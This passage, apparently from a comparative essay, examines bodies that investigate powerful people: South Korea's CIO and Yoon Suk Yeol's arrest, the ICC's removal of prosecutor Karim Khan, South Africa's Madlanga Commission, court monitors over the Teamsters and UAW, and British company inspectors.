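The CIO can charge far fewer people than it can investigate. It can prosecute judges, prosecutors and the most senior police officers, the people ordinary prosecutors would find most awkward to charge. In all other cases, including those against presidents and ministers, it has to send its findings to the prosecution service, which decides whether to charge.

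The CIO can also take cases from other agencies. Police and prosecutors who find signs of a crime by a senior official must notify it. If they are already investigating, the CIO's chief can consider how far the case has progressed and whether they can be fair, then require them to hand it over. A reluctant agency therefore cannot keep the case and work slowly, as it could under a body that only directs investigations, but the CIO must then investigate the case itself.

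The office has few people for this work. Its founding law capped it at 25 prosecutors, including the chief and deputy chief, and 40 investigators. At full strength, it would have one prosecutor for about every 350 judges, prosecutors, civil servants and police officers in Chang's figures. Its prosecutors serve renewable three-year terms, which makes the job less attractive than a career in the ordinary prosecution service.

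The CIO won no convictions during its first chief's term, which ended in January 2024. Later that month, in its most prominent case up to then, a court convicted Son Jun-sung, a senior prosecutor accused of helping an opposition party file criminal complaints against the governing side before an election. An appeals court acquitted him that December, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2025. By then the CIO had begun investigating a much more senior official.

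### The arrest of Yoon Suk Yeol

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, banned political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got in and voted the decree down within hours. Police, prosecutors and the Corruption Investigation Office for High-ranking Officials (CIO) all began to investigate him.

The Korean constitution protects a sitting president from prosecution for every crime except insurrection and treason. The list of crimes the CIO can investigate by law includes abuse of authority but not insurrection, so the CIO argued that it could investigate an insurrection connected with an abuse of authority. Police had clear authority over insurrection, but the CIO used its power to take cases to demand this one, and by mid-December the police and prosecutors had handed over the parts that concerned Yoon. This moved the investigation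 from an agency with undisputed authority to one whose authority Yoon could challenge.

Yoon ignored the CIO's summonses. The CIO obtained an arrest warrant, and its investigators went to his residence on 3 January 2025, but presidential guards and soldiers blocked them, and they left after a standoff of several hours. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Yoon's Competence Dispute over "Improper CIO Arrest Warrant"*, the CIO did not try again before the warrant expired on 6 January. It tried to hand the arrest over to the police, who objected that this was legally doubtful. A court issued a new warrant on 7 January.

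On 15 January the CIO returned with a far larger force of police and arrested him. The CIO had the legal power to arrest a president, but even its entire staff could not have done so without another agency's officers. Bodies such as the Lokpal depend on other agencies in the same way.

The CIO, a permanent office, also could not charge Yoon. It sent the case to the prosecution service, which wanted more time to investigate while he was in custody. A court refused, partly because it saw no clear basis for prosecutors to redo the CIO's work. The prosecutors charged him on 26 January. In March another court released him. It calculated that the permitted detention had run out some hours before the charge, and added that the doubts about the CIO's authority needed to be resolved. In June the National Assembly created a temporary special prosecutor for the martial law cases, who had Yoon detained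 again in July.

### What the courts said about the CIO's authority

Courts have since accepted the CIO's argument. On 16 January 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to five years in prison for offences that included obstructing his arrest and falsifying documents, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-president sentenced to 5 years in prison in first martial law-linked ruling* (2026). His lawyers had argued that the CIO had no authority over insurrection, so he had not resisted a lawful arrest. Financial News (2026) reported that the written judgment instead recognised the CIO's authority to investigate.

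A different panel of the same court sentenced Yoon to life in prison on 19 February for leading an insurrection. Its presiding judge, Jee Kui-yeon, had also led the panel that released Yoon the year before. This time the judges settled the question they had raised then, ruling that prosecutors may investigate an offence directly connected with one on their own list, and that the complaint against Yoon for abuse of authority was directly connected with the insurrection. The Asia Business Daily reports that the judges relied on a Supreme Court precedent that appeared during the trial, and held that the CIO could investigate the insurrection too. *Former President Yoon Suk Yeol Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Leading Insurrection* (2026), a post on the legal blog KLawGuru, gives the same account of the ruling.

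In April the Seoul High Court increased the sentence in the obstruction case to seven years. Its judge said that Yoon had used security officials "like a private army" (Michigan Public, 2026). The Supreme Court upheld the sentence on 9 July and found no legal error in the High Court's ruling (Kapoor, *South Korea top court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence*, 2026). The offences included using the guards to resist arrest illegally (ICTJ, *South Korea's Supreme Court Upholds Prison Sentence for Yoon*, 2026), so the decision strongly supports the view that the CIO's warrants were valid. The Constitutional Court separately dismissed Yoon's claim that the second warrant had infringed his powers as president.

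The CIO won the argument, but it took a year, during which its most important case might have collapsed. The National Assembly could have avoided this risk by adding insurrection to the list in 2020, when insurrection was the one serious crime a sitting president was likely to be charged with.

### The 2026 changes to police and prosecution powers

South Korea has been taking investigations away from its prosecutors, whose power was the reason for creating the CIO. Prosecutors lost the authority to direct police investigations in 2021. In 2026 the governing Democratic Party pushed through amendments to the Criminal Procedure Act that, according to Chang, abolish their remaining power to carry out supplementary investigations. A separate reform moves major cases to a new Serious Crimes Investigation Office and leaves prosecutors to decide whether to charge.

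The amendments also give investigative powers to the highest police ranks, including the commissioner general, who controls police personnel and budgets. This creates the conflict of interest that directing bodies are supposed to solve, and prosecutors can no longer step in to check the police's work. Another provision adds grounds on which courts can dismiss a prosecution. The opposition says it could mainly benefit President Lee Jae Myung, who faced charges dating from before he took office.

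Chang's column is an opinion piece hostile to the governing party, but its proposal does not depend on that hostility. Chang would extend the CIO's authority to about 600 more police officers, including the heads of local police stations. Station chiefs run major investigations and have great influence in their areas, but most are currently too junior for the CIO to investigate. In a recent murder case in Gwangju, senior police allegedly concealed or manipulated parts of the investigation. Under the proposal, the CIO would cover more than eight times as many police officers, so it would need more investigators.

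## The International Criminal Court and South Africa: judges who assess or refer but do not direct

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression. Its 125 member states elect its chief prosecutor, and only they can remove the prosecutor. In 2024 colleagues of a junior lawyer accused the prosecutor, Karim Khan, of sexual misconduct toward her, which he denies. Three judges from outside the court later assessed the evidence, but they had no control over the investigators who collected it. In 2025 South Africa gave a retired judge far stronger powers, including the power to summon ministers and search premises. But he can only refer suspected crimes to other agencies, mainly the police, whom he is investigating.

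### The case against Karim Khan

In May 2024 two of the lawyer's co-workers reported the alleged misconduct to the Independent Oversight Mechanism, the ICC's internal watchdog. The watchdog closed the case after five days, when the lawyer decided against a formal complaint because she feared retaliation, according to AP. Investigations that stop when the complainant withdraws are least effective when the suspect has power over the complainant, as Khan did as head of the office where the lawyer worked.

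The allegations became public that October, and Khan himself asked the watchdog to investigate. The watchdog mentioned possible conflicts of interest and said it would not object to an outside investigation if the woman wanted one. The president of the Assembly of States Parties, which includes all the member states, then turned to the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS). The OIOS investigates misconduct inside the United Nations, which the ICC is not part of.

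Most of the dates below come from *Q&A on the Disciplinary Proceedings Involving the ICC Prosecutor* (2026), which the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) and five other organisations wrote because there was so little official information. Middle East Eye gives the length of the UN report.

| Date | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The ICC's watchdog | Closed the complaint within days |
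| November 2024 | UN investigators | Began an outside investigation |
| 11 December 2025 | UN investigators | Submitted a 150-page report with over 5,000 pages of evidence |
| 9 March 2026 | Three judges | Advised, in 85 pages, that the findings did not establish misconduct |
| 8 June 2026 | The Assembly's executive committee | Found serious misconduct and suspended Khan |
| 24 July 2026 | The Assembly | Removed Khan with the votes of 82 of the 125 states |

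Khan went on leave in May 2025 and his two deputies took over the office, so witnesses on his staff no longer took orders from him. Several told AP that they still feared retaliation if he came back.

### Facts that nobody had settled

The UN report found evidence that Khan had "nonconsensual sexual contact" with the woman in his office, at his home and on official trips, according to AP, which saw a copy. But finding evidence for an allegation is different from finding that it is true. In Opinio Juris' *An Interview with Sareta Ashraph, Lead Counsel for Karim Khan KC* (2026), Ashraph says the report made 137 individual findings but reached firm conclusions only on undisputed matters, such as which jobs people held.

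The Bureau, the 21-state executive committee of the Assembly of States Parties, appointed the three judges to advise on whether Khan's behaviour amounted to misconduct. The investigators were not supposed to decide that. The Assembly's *Statement by the ASP Presidency* (2025) said the judges would assess the report under the court's own legal rules. The Bureau told them to "focus strictly on the legal characterization of facts" and not to look for new ones.

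This division of work makes sense only if the investigators have already decided what happened. Khan and the woman gave contradictory accounts, and the judges complained that the UN report neither resolved the contradictions nor said which witnesses the investigators believed. The judges could not settle these questions themselves, because they had only a written record and no authority to reopen it. They said that with so many disputes unresolved, any attempt to assess the findings was "almost destined for fruitlessness". Karnavas (2026), in *Institutional Protection and Investigative Failure*, quotes an association of international prosecutors that called the arrangement a "fundamental procedural mismatch".

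The investigators' terms of reference are secret, so it is unclear whether they were told not to decide questions of credibility or misunderstood their task. FIDH notes that the ICC's own oversight body, whose role they took over, normally tests the evidence and decides whether it supports an allegation.

The judges still felt obliged to answer, and unanimously advised that the UN's findings "do not establish misconduct or breach of duty under the relevant legal framework". Khan's lawyers say this cleared him. FIDH says it did not, because the judges also wrote that they could not say definitively whether the misconduct had happened. The judges found the case unproven, which is a good reason not to punish someone, but they did not find the accusation false.

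A power to direct would have helped here by letting the judges send the investigators back to question witnesses again and record whom they believed, much as the Lokpal claims it can do with the CBI. There are no reports that the judges even asked OIOS to clear up the disputes. While planning panels for future complaints, the member states had considered letting them supervise or even replace the watchdog's investigations, but chose panels that only advise once an investigation is over.

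### The Bureau disagrees with the judges

The rules allow the Bureau to reject a panel's advice, but it must explain its legal reasoning to the Assembly, according to *Removing the ICC Prosecutor?* (Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev, 2026). On 8 June the Bureau voted by a two-thirds majority to suspend Khan and send his case to the full Assembly. Its decision was confidential, but Reuters saw documents in which the Bureau said that Khan had an inappropriate sexual relationship with a junior lawyer and should lose his job (carried by Prothom Alo as *International Criminal Court members dismiss prosecutor Khan over sexual misconduct allegation*). The Bureau found the relationship proved beyond reasonable doubt and said that with such a "power imbalance" it "could never be appropriate", according to Cameroon Concord News' *International Criminal Court removes Karim Khan as chief prosecutor*.

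On that reasoning, the Bureau had to find that there had been a sexual relationship, which Khan denies, but did not have to decide whether the woman had consented. So a committee of diplomats, apparently working from the UN's evidence and written submissions, resolved a conflict between witnesses that three judges thought they could not resolve on the same evidence.

Even the rules for the final vote were disputed. Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev expected one vote on whether there was serious misconduct, which would need two-thirds of the states voting, and a second on removal, which would need at least 63 states. They thought the Assembly could also find no misconduct and close the case. FIDH thought the states would vote only on removal, and that the Bureau would have to choose a lesser penalty if they voted against it. The margin was large enough on either reading. The Assembly's president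 announced that 82 states had found serious misconduct and decided to remove Khan, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official*. Cameroon Concord News reports that 13 states voted against and 15 abstained.

### Was the process fair?

Khan's lawyers objected most strongly to diplomats overruling judges whom the diplomats had chosen. Ashraph argues that the tribunal handling employment disputes at many international organisations, including the ICC, expects decision-makers to defer considerably to advisory panels that have done their work properly. She also says the defence had no say in designing the procedure, which the Bureau created for this one complaint. After the vote, Tayab Ali, another of Khan's lawyers, said Khan never had a fair opportunity to be heard. The Opinio Juris interview was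 friendly, since the interviewer had recently resigned as a special adviser to Khan.

However, the academics Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev make some of the same criticisms. They say that the court's statute gave no basis for bringing in the UN investigators, that the Assembly amended its rules while the case was under way, and that the Bureau then asked for new submissions in apparent conflict with the amended rules.

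The parties also disagreed about the standard of proof. The judges required proof beyond reasonable doubt because the employment tribunal requires it in disciplinary cases against staff. FIDH questions whether this applies to an elected official, and argues that judges who were not allowed to find facts had no reason to apply any standard of proof. Ashraph replies that it would be "alarmingly disingenuous" to lower the standard after the judges had reported. She is right about the timing. The Bureau could reasonably have chosen a lower standard for a case about someone's job, but only before anyone knew what result each standard would give.

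Politics made every decision harder to trust. In May 2024 Khan had requested an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the United States later imposed sanctions on Khan and other ICC officials. Khan's lawyers have described the allegations as part of an orchestrated campaign to discredit him. FIDH says there is no public evidence that the staff who raised them were part of a plot. Removing Khan did not cancel the warrants, which only judges can withdraw.

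The organisations that took up the woman's case had different complaints. According to FIDH, the employment tribunal treats an employee's harassment claim and the punishment of the accused as separate matters, but there is no public sign that the ICC ever ruled on the woman's claim. The organisations had also wanted the panel to include specialists in workplace misconduct and gender-based violence as well as judges. Ashraph says one of the three judges is known for rulings on women's rights. Private intelligence firms reportedly spent months collecting sensitive information about the woman and her family. She told AP she had "been left with little dignity and no privacy". When the Bureau announced Khan's suspension without mentioning her, Danya Chaikel of FIDH called her "almost invisible", according to ABC News' *A sexual misconduct probe against ICC's chief prosecutor* (2026).

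Many of these objections arose because the member states designed the process during the case. Since Khan was already known to be the suspect, any change to the rules could look like an attempt to help or hurt him. If the states had decided beforehand who would judge credibility, and by what standard, they would have spared both Khan and the woman much of the uncertainty.

Khan has promised to challenge his removal, but it is unclear where he can. The employment tribunal has heard ICC judges' disputes over their terms of appointment, but has never ruled on the removal of an elected official. Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the court, wrote in early September that the deputies were still in charge and that there was no timetable for electing a new prosecutor.

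### South Africa's Madlanga Commission

On 6 July 2025 Nhlanhla Mkhwanazi, the police commissioner of South Africa's KwaZulu-Natal province, held a press conference and alleged that a drug cartel had infiltrated the police, the courts and politics. He accused the police minister, Senzo Mchunu, of undermining investigations into political killings. Mchunu denies wrongdoing. A week after the press conference, President Cyril Ramaphosa placed Mchunu on leave and announced a commission of inquiry. Mbuyiseli Madlanga, who retired from the Constitutional Court that month, chairs the commission, and two senior advocates sit with him.

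Unlike the judges in Khan's case, the Madlanga Commission can establish facts itself. Daily Maverick's *Commission to probe Mkhwanazi allegations will have power to refer cases* reports that it can summon witnesses, demand documents, search premises and seize evidence. It can sit in private to protect witnesses or investigations, and it can refer matters to the authorities for "immediate criminal investigation and urgent decisions on prosecution" without waiting for its final report. But the president sets the commission's deadlines and writes its terms of reference, which he can amend at any time, so its independence depends partly on his restraint.

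A summons from such a commission is hard to ignore. Former president Jacob Zuma was jailed for contempt after defying an order to testify before the Zondo Commission, an earlier inquiry into corruption, according to Reuters' *Has organised crime penetrated South Africa's police and justice system?* (2026). The Madlanga Commission heard about 110 witnesses in its first year of hearings, including police officers, prosecutors and members of parliament. SAnews' *Madlanga Commission marks one year since first hearings* (2026) reports that the commission was a party to three High Court applications in that time. The court dismissed one, and the applicants withdrew the other two. People the Lokpal pursues have had much more success in court, perhaps because the Lokpal's decisions can lead directly to a trial.

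Testifying was dangerous. Marius van der Merwe had given evidence as "Witness D", and on 5 December 2025 a gunman killed him in front of his family. The Citizen's *Madlanga commission's list of rogues grows with suspensions, arrests and assassinations* reports that prosecutors have charged a former member of an elite police unit with the murder. The commission granted 19 of about 22 requests for private hearings, though it later revoked one, but a private hearing offers little protection if a witness fears members of the police.

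### What happened after the referrals

The commission gave Ramaphosa its first interim report on 17 December 2025. It had found prima facie evidence of wrongdoing by five police officers and nine current or former officials of Ekurhuleni, a municipality near Johannesburg. Ramaphosa accepted the recommendations and ordered the acting police minister and the national police commissioner, Fannie Masemola, to set up a special task team (Dolley, 2026, *Ramaphosa appoints special task team to probe 'murder, corruption' against 14 officials*). The team had three months to finish its investigations (Mokwena, *Corruption Revealed*).

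A second interim report followed on 29 May 2026 and named four people, one of whom had also been in the first. The Citizen's *Second Madlanga recommendations* (2026) lists what had happened to the people in both reports by early August. At least seven of the original fourteen had resigned, lost their jobs or faced arrest. These are some of the best-known cases:

| Person referred | Position | What followed |
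|---|---|---|
| Richard Shibiri | Head of the police organised crime unit | Dismissed for misconduct |
| Lesetja Senona | Provincial head of the Hawks, a specialised crime unit | Resigned |
| Shadrack Sibiya | Deputy national police commissioner | Suspended since July 2025 |
| Fannie Nkosi | Police sergeant | Arrested in April, in custody |
| Julius Mkhwanazi (no relation of Nhlanhla) | Deputy chief of Ekurhuleni's municipal police | Arrested in April and again in August |
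| Brown Mogotsi | Businessman with political connections | Arrested in May, in custody |

The police suspended nine other officers on the day they announced Shibiri's dismissal (Cruywagen, 2026, *Madlanga Commission fallout deepens as Shibiri dismissed, nine officers suspended*). Most inquiries do not produce consequences this quickly. Cruywagen (2026), in *Top cops in the dock*, credits the commission's power of immediate referral, which he says gave it "real teeth". That power is probably part of the explanation, but the police were also acting on the president's orders, and large audiences were watching the hearings live. The Zondo Commission was slower, but the government says that by the end of 2025 it had recovered more than 16 billion rand (about $900 million) in assets linked to that inquiry.

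### The police commissioner in court

Masemola, who set up the task team, soon became a defendant. Until then, the team investigating corruption at the top of the police had worked for a man who was himself under suspicion. On 21 April 2026 he appeared in court, charged with breaking the law on public finances over a police health contract worth 360 million rand (about $20 million). The contract had gone to a company owned by Vusimuzi "Cat" Matlala, an alleged underworld figure. Twelve senior police officials were also among the accused.

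A separate agency, the Investigating Directorate Against Corruption, had pursued Masemola. If South Africa had relied only on the police task team, police detectives would have had to arrest their own commissioner.

In July, Madlanga told Andrea Johnson, the directorate's former head, that Masemola's arrest was "calculated" and meant to embarrass him, according to Nemakonde (2026), in *Masemola's arrest 'calculated' and meant to 'embarrass' him, Madlanga tells Andrea Johnson*. Johnson conceded that prosecutors should have kept Masemola's case separate from the others, but denied wanting to embarrass him. Madlanga could question her in public months after the arrest, but he had no authority to tell the directorate how to handle the case at the time.

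He does not seem to want that authority. When journalists began to write about arrests by the "Madlanga Task Team", the commission objected that the team belonged to the police, and its spokesperson said that arresting people "is at odds with the judicial function". The police agreed to change the name, according to The Citizen's *Madlanga Commission clarifies special task team arrests*. The concern was not new, since the Constitutional Court had earlier stopped a judge from heading a state investigation unit. A judge who orders an arrest may then find it harder to weigh the suspect's evidence fairly, and several of the people arrested were witnesses before the commission.

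### Extensions and unfinished business

The commission's final report has been delayed by about ten months. The commission originally had six months, a short time for an inquiry into the police, prosecutors, intelligence services, courts and prisons, and its report was due in March 2026. In July Ramaphosa moved the deadline to 16 November, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). In September eNCA's *New deadline for Madlanga Commission* (2026) reported that he had extended it again, to 25 January 2027.

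The president's office also took six weeks to announce the first set of referrals and ten weeks to announce the second, in the South African Government's *President Cyril Ramaphosa notes recommendations and referrals of the Second Interim Report*. The wait may not have delayed the cases against Nkosi and Mogotsi, because the police had already arrested them when Ramaphosa received the second report. But a president who wanted to protect someone could use such a wait to warn them.

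Neither interim report publicly named a minister for criminal investigation. The commission held private hearings in October 2026, partly to protect continuing investigations. Public hearings resumed on 9 November with Matlala as the first witness and Mchunu due to appear under subpoena, according to The Citizen's *Madlanga Commission back in focus as 'Cat' Matlala set for high-stakes testimony* (2026). Later that month Reuters reported that the commission had not established the allegations and that no court had tested them.

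If the final report refers Mchunu, police and prosecutors will decide whether to pursue him. They may include his main accuser, Nhlanhla Mkhwanazi, who was nominated in November to lead the Hawks, who investigate serious corruption. Mkhwanazi may well be the right person to clean up the police, but Mchunu could fairly object to being investigated by his accuser, and the commission has no power to assign the case to anyone else.

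## Trade unions and companies: outside investigators over private leaders

The leaders of private organisations can also control whoever would investigate them. A union president may choose the officials who hear complaints, and a company's directors hire its lawyers. American courts have placed outside investigators over the leaders of two of the country's largest trade unions, and a British minister can send inspectors into a company to question its directors. None of these investigators can bring a criminal charge, but the American ones can seek to have a union leader removed.

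### The lawsuit against the Teamsters

In the 1980s the International Brotherhood of Teamsters, which represents truck drivers and many other workers, was the largest private-sector union in the United States. In 1986 a presidential commission found strong evidence that the Mafia influenced 38 of the union's local branches and regional councils. Prosecutors had already convicted one Teamsters president after Senate hearings in the late 1950s, and another, Jimmy Hoffa, went to prison in the 1960s. *Breaking the Devil's Pact*, a history by Jacobs and Cooperman, reports that scores of prosecutions had failed to reform the union. Each conviction removed one person but left in place the people who had helped them gain power.

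In June 1988 Rudolph Giuliani, then the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, instead brought a civil lawsuit under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which lets the government ask a court to reorganise a body that criminals have corrupted. The approach had already worked on a smaller scale in New Jersey, where a judge appointed a trustee to run a Teamsters branch after a year-long trial. Reforming that branch, one of nearly 700 in the union, took thirteen years.

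Giuliani's complaint named the union, its executive board, 19 of its officials and 26 alleged mobsters. The union had persuaded 264 members of Congress to sign a petition against the lawsuit, but in March 1989 its leaders agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a judge issues as an enforceable court order. They kept their jobs but had to accept three court-appointed officers. One investigated wrongdoing, one ruled on the charges, and one supervised elections in which members, instead of convention delegates, would choose the union's top officials.

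The decree also barred Teamsters from racketeering and from knowingly associating with organised crime groups, according to FreightWaves' *Fed monitoring of Teamsters, started in the 80’s, is ending*. Having dinner with a mobster is not a crime, so the ban on association let the officers remove people whom prosecutors could not charge.

### Charges and expulsions

The investigations officer was Charles Carberry, a former prosecutor. Frederick Lacey, a former federal judge, decided the cases as administrator. An accused official had 30 days to prepare a defence before a closed hearing, and Lacey could remove the official for "just cause", a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt (Los Angeles Times, *Court-Appointed Overseer Seeks to Oust 10 Veteran Officers of Teamsters Union*). Carberry sought to remove ten officers at once in December 1989, nine months after the settlement.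 In a later charge against the president of a New York branch, he cited the paragraph of the court order that gave him his powers, so the accused could see that they did not come from the union (Independent Review Board archive, 1991).

The union's leaders soon regretted the settlement and fought it in court. Jacobs and Cooperman write that the officers and the judge, David Edelstein, issued hundreds of orders and opinions to make the union comply. Between 1989 and 1992 Carberry brought scores of cases, and within a few years the officers had expelled dozens of officials. The grounds included belonging to the Mafia, associating with its members, stealing from the union and obstructing the officers' investigations. Because obstruction was itself a ground, an official could not safely keep quiet or hide records even if the original allegation was weak.

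A three-member Independent Review Board replaced Lacey and Carberry's arrangement in 1992. The government appointed Lacey to the board, the union appointed a second member, and Edelstein appointed the third. Carberry became the board's chief investigator. The union regained control of its daily business, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Internal Review Board*. It also gained a role in charging and punishing its own members, but the board still did most of the investigating and supervised the union's decisions.

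### How the union's presidents fared

Ron Carey, an outsider whom reformers supported, won the first direct election in December 1991. He won again in 1996, by 52% to 48%. Investigators then found that his campaign had diverted union money to his re-election. The election officer refused to certify the result, and an appeals officer barred him from the rerun. In July 1998 the board concluded that Carey knew or should have known about the scheme, and expelled him from the union for life.

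Prosecutors later charged Carey with perjury, and in 2001 a jury acquitted him on every count. His expulsion stood because it did not depend on proof that he had lied. A rule that covers what leaders should have known makes it harder for them to protect themselves by not asking questions. It also means a leader can lose a career over conduct that no court has found criminal.

James P. Hoffa, the son of Jimmy Hoffa, won the rerun in December 1998 and promised to end the decree. To show that the union could police itself, he hired Edwin Stier, who had been the trustee of the New Jersey branch, to run an internal anti-corruption unit called Project RISE. Stier and his chief investigator, a former FBI official, resigned in 2004, saying Hoffa was blocking their investigations and refusing to act against corrupt branches. Stier had the experience for the job, but he worked for the president whose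 allies he was investigating, so when Hoffa allegedly blocked him, he could only resign.

Hoffa kept the presidency for more than two decades, and his administration faced its own charges of obstruction after the government and the union agreed to replace the review board. Under a court order of February 2015, which the Office of the Election Supervisor describes, the union had to maintain a permanent disciplinary system with two officers. An Independent Investigations Officer looks into wrongdoing and recommends charges. These usually go to the union's president, who holds a hearing and decides on a penalty, and an Independent Review Officer then makes the final decision, as Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a reform group within the union, explains in TDU's *What is the Teamster Anti-Corruption Program?*

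Separating the two jobs answers an obvious complaint about the old board, that it both supervised investigations and judged their results. But according to TDU's *changes to the independent review board*, the first two people to hold the new posts had sat on that board, and Carberry's investigators stayed too. The new system also gave the president a chance to protect friends. Joseph diGenova, the first investigations officer, devoted his first annual report to accusing Hoffa's administration of obstructing him to shield an ally, Vice President Rome Aloise. TDU's *Investigations Officer Blasts Hoffa Administration* quotes him as writing that the case "reeks with the IBT's bad faith". TDU had campaigned against Hoffa for years, but the words are diGenova's, and the union had originally chosen him for the old board.

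Unlike Stier, diGenova had a court's backing. In December 2016 Judge Loretta Preska, who had taken over the case, ordered the union to give investigators more than 32,000 documents because the investigators needed them to investigate high-ranking officials. TDU's *Hoffa Watch* reported the order along with another delay in the disciplinary proceedings, so the court could help an investigator obtain evidence without bringing the case to a quick end.

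### The end of the Teamsters investigations officer

The union has gradually gained control over appointments. Teamsters (2020) announced that it had chosen its election supervisor without needing the government's agreement for the first time since 1991. In 2026 the union appointed Timothy Hillman, a former federal judge, as investigations officer for five years and reappointed Barbara Jones, another former judge, as review officer, according to TDU's *New Teamster Investigations Officer Appointed*.

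Hillman will not complete his term, because in June 2026 the union and the Justice Department asked Preska to abolish his post from 31 December, and she agreed in early September. The union's president, Sean O'Brien, called this the end of the longest monitorship of any organisation in American history, according to Deniz (2026), in *U.S. District Court Grants End to 37-Year Federal Monitorship of Teamsters Union*. Under the motion, though, Jones stays for three more years, or longer if she thinks the union has failed to maintain its disciplinary and audit systems. TDU's *Teamsters and Justice Department Move to Amend Monitoring of Union* adds that an outside director must then oversee those systems permanently.

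Preska had good grounds for the change. *After 37 years, federal oversight of Teamsters ends* (Gruenberg, 2026) reports that the oversight was costing members $4.5 million a year and had produced only three cases in two years, all minor. Jones told her that the union could now detect and deal with major corruption by itself. But there may have been few cases partly because officials knew somebody outside was watching, and Project RISE is a reason to doubt an internal system that has not yet had to investigate a president.

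The decision also shows how a consent decree can depend on politics. Joe Henry, a veteran Teamster and reformer who welcomed the ruling, told Gruenberg that its timing was due to O'Brien's close relationship with President Trump. There is no proof of this, and Preska had to approve the change on its merits. But the Justice Department was the other party to the settlement, so once it joined the union's request, neither side argued for keeping the investigations officer.

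### The United Auto Workers

Oversight of the United Auto Workers (UAW) began after three Fiat Chrysler executives and more than a dozen union officials, including two former presidents, were convicted of crimes such as racketeering, embezzlement and tax evasion. The union settled with the Justice Department in 2020, and a federal court in Michigan appointed Neil Barofsky, a New York lawyer, as monitor. He can investigate corruption, bring disciplinary charges and supervise elections, and he reports to the court. A separate adjudications officer rules on contested charges.

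Members voted in 2021 to elect their leaders directly, and Shawn Fain won the presidency in the first such election. He then led successful strikes against the three big Detroit carmakers. In early 2024 he took duties away from Margaret Mock, the secretary-treasurer, whom he accused of misconduct, and from Rich Boyer, the vice president responsible for dealings with the carmaker Stellantis. Barofsky began to investigate whether Fain was retaliating against them.

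Barofsky had a court order, but he soon had to spend time arguing with the union over which documents he could read. In June 2024 he told the court that the union had handed over only a small part of what he had asked for, and accused it of obstructing him. The union wanted its own lawyers to review the material first. An organisation is entitled to protect confidential legal advice, but when its president is the suspect, the lawyers reviewing the documents work for an organisation he runs.

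In April 2026 Barofsky told the judge that Fain's accusations against Mock were false and retaliatory, although he also found "significant dysfunction" in how the union managed its strike fund's investments (Berg, 2026, *UAW Monitor Clears Treasurer, Faults Investment Oversight*). In June he filed his findings on Boyer. *Monitor Says UAW Prez Retaliated Against VP For Favor Snub* (Brill, 2026) summarised them as showing that Fain punished Boyer for refusing to do him favours. Fain had pushed for bonuses at a Stellantis training centre that would have benefited his fiancée, and had pressed Stellantis and union leaders to intervene in her sister's workplace injury compensation claim. Barofsky found that Fain took duties away from Boyer after Boyer resisted some of this. *Federal monitor says UAW head Fain abused authority; Fain denies claims* (The Straits Times) reported that some of the evidence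 could justify discipline but that Barofsky had put off the decision.

Fain denies wrongdoing. He says he sidelined Boyer for being too soft on Stellantis and for trying to hire relatives, and that Barofsky holds a grudge because the union called for a ceasefire in Gaza. The Nation's *The War on the UAW* reports that Fain and Barofsky had argued privately over Gaza for two years. A monitor's political views should not affect the case, but a hostile exchange with the suspect about a matter outside the monitor's job makes any later finding look personal. Even if Barofsky holds a grudge, the requests concerning Fain's fiancée and her sister would still matter if the evidence for them is sound.

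The June report came out about six weeks before the union sent members their ballots. In the opinion column *Monitor Amok!*, Meyerson (2026) accused Barofsky of taking sides in the election. But if Barofsky had waited until after the vote, his critics could have said he kept damaging facts from voters. Because he took two years to investigate Boyer's complaint, he had no good date to publish the report. A monitor can avoid some of this trouble with a rule, fixed well before any election, on when to publish findings about candidates.

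Fain won with more than 68% of the vote, according to Common Dreams' *'The Membership Has Spoken'*. The union published its count on 13 October (Mayhugh 2026, *Unofficial Results of the 2026 UAW International Officer Election*). With eight of the nine regions counted, Boyer had 14%, and Mock was far behind in her own race. Fain's allies also won every executive board seat they sought (Campbell 2026, *UAW's Fain Wins Reelection, Unofficial Results Show*).

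The vote does not settle whether Barofsky's findings are right. Only a little over 10% of members and retirees returned ballots, and most of the dozen members Truthout interviewed for *Shawn Fain’s Victory in United Auto Workers Elections* cared more about pay and pensions than about quarrels at headquarters. Carey's expulsion shows that an outside body can remove a president members have just re-elected. But Barofsky would now have to justify bringing charges against someone voters chose after he published his findings. The Justice Department has also opened an investigation into the claims about Fain's fiancée and her sister, which Fain calls politically motivated.

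### British company inspectors

In Britain, a minister can appoint inspectors to investigate a company without first winning or settling a lawsuit. The Companies Act 1985 allows this if there are signs of fraud, misconduct by the company's managers or unfair treatment of its shareholders. A court can also order the minister to appoint them. The inspectors are usually a senior barrister and an accountant.

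Directors must hand over documents, attend interviews and give any other help they reasonably can. The inspectors can question them under oath. If a director refuses to answer, the inspectors can report this to a court, which can punish the director as if for contempt. The inspectors then write a report, which the minister may publish. They cannot dismiss anyone, but the government can use their findings to ask a court to ban a director from running companies.

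The carmaker MG Rover collapsed in April 2005, and the minister appointed inspectors the following month. Their inquiry took more than four years, until September 2009, and cost about £16 million. The Serious Fraud Office decided not to open a criminal investigation, but four directors later agreed to bans from running companies. Like Carey, they were barred from office without being convicted of a crime.

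The weak point is the appointment of inspectors, because a minister who is close to a company, or whose department has had dealings with it, can decline to send them unless a court intervenes. The minister also decides whether to publish the report.

### *Saunders v. United Kingdom* and compelled answers

Ernest Saunders was chief executive of the brewer Guinness when it took over the whisky company Distillers in 1986. Guinness was offering its own shares as part of the payment, and buyers who had been secretly promised compensation or fees bought Guinness shares to keep the share price up. Inspectors questioned Saunders nine times in 1987, and he had to answer or risk up to two years in prison. At his trial, prosecutors spent three days reading the transcripts to the jury, partly to contradict what he said in court. The jury convicted him in 1990.

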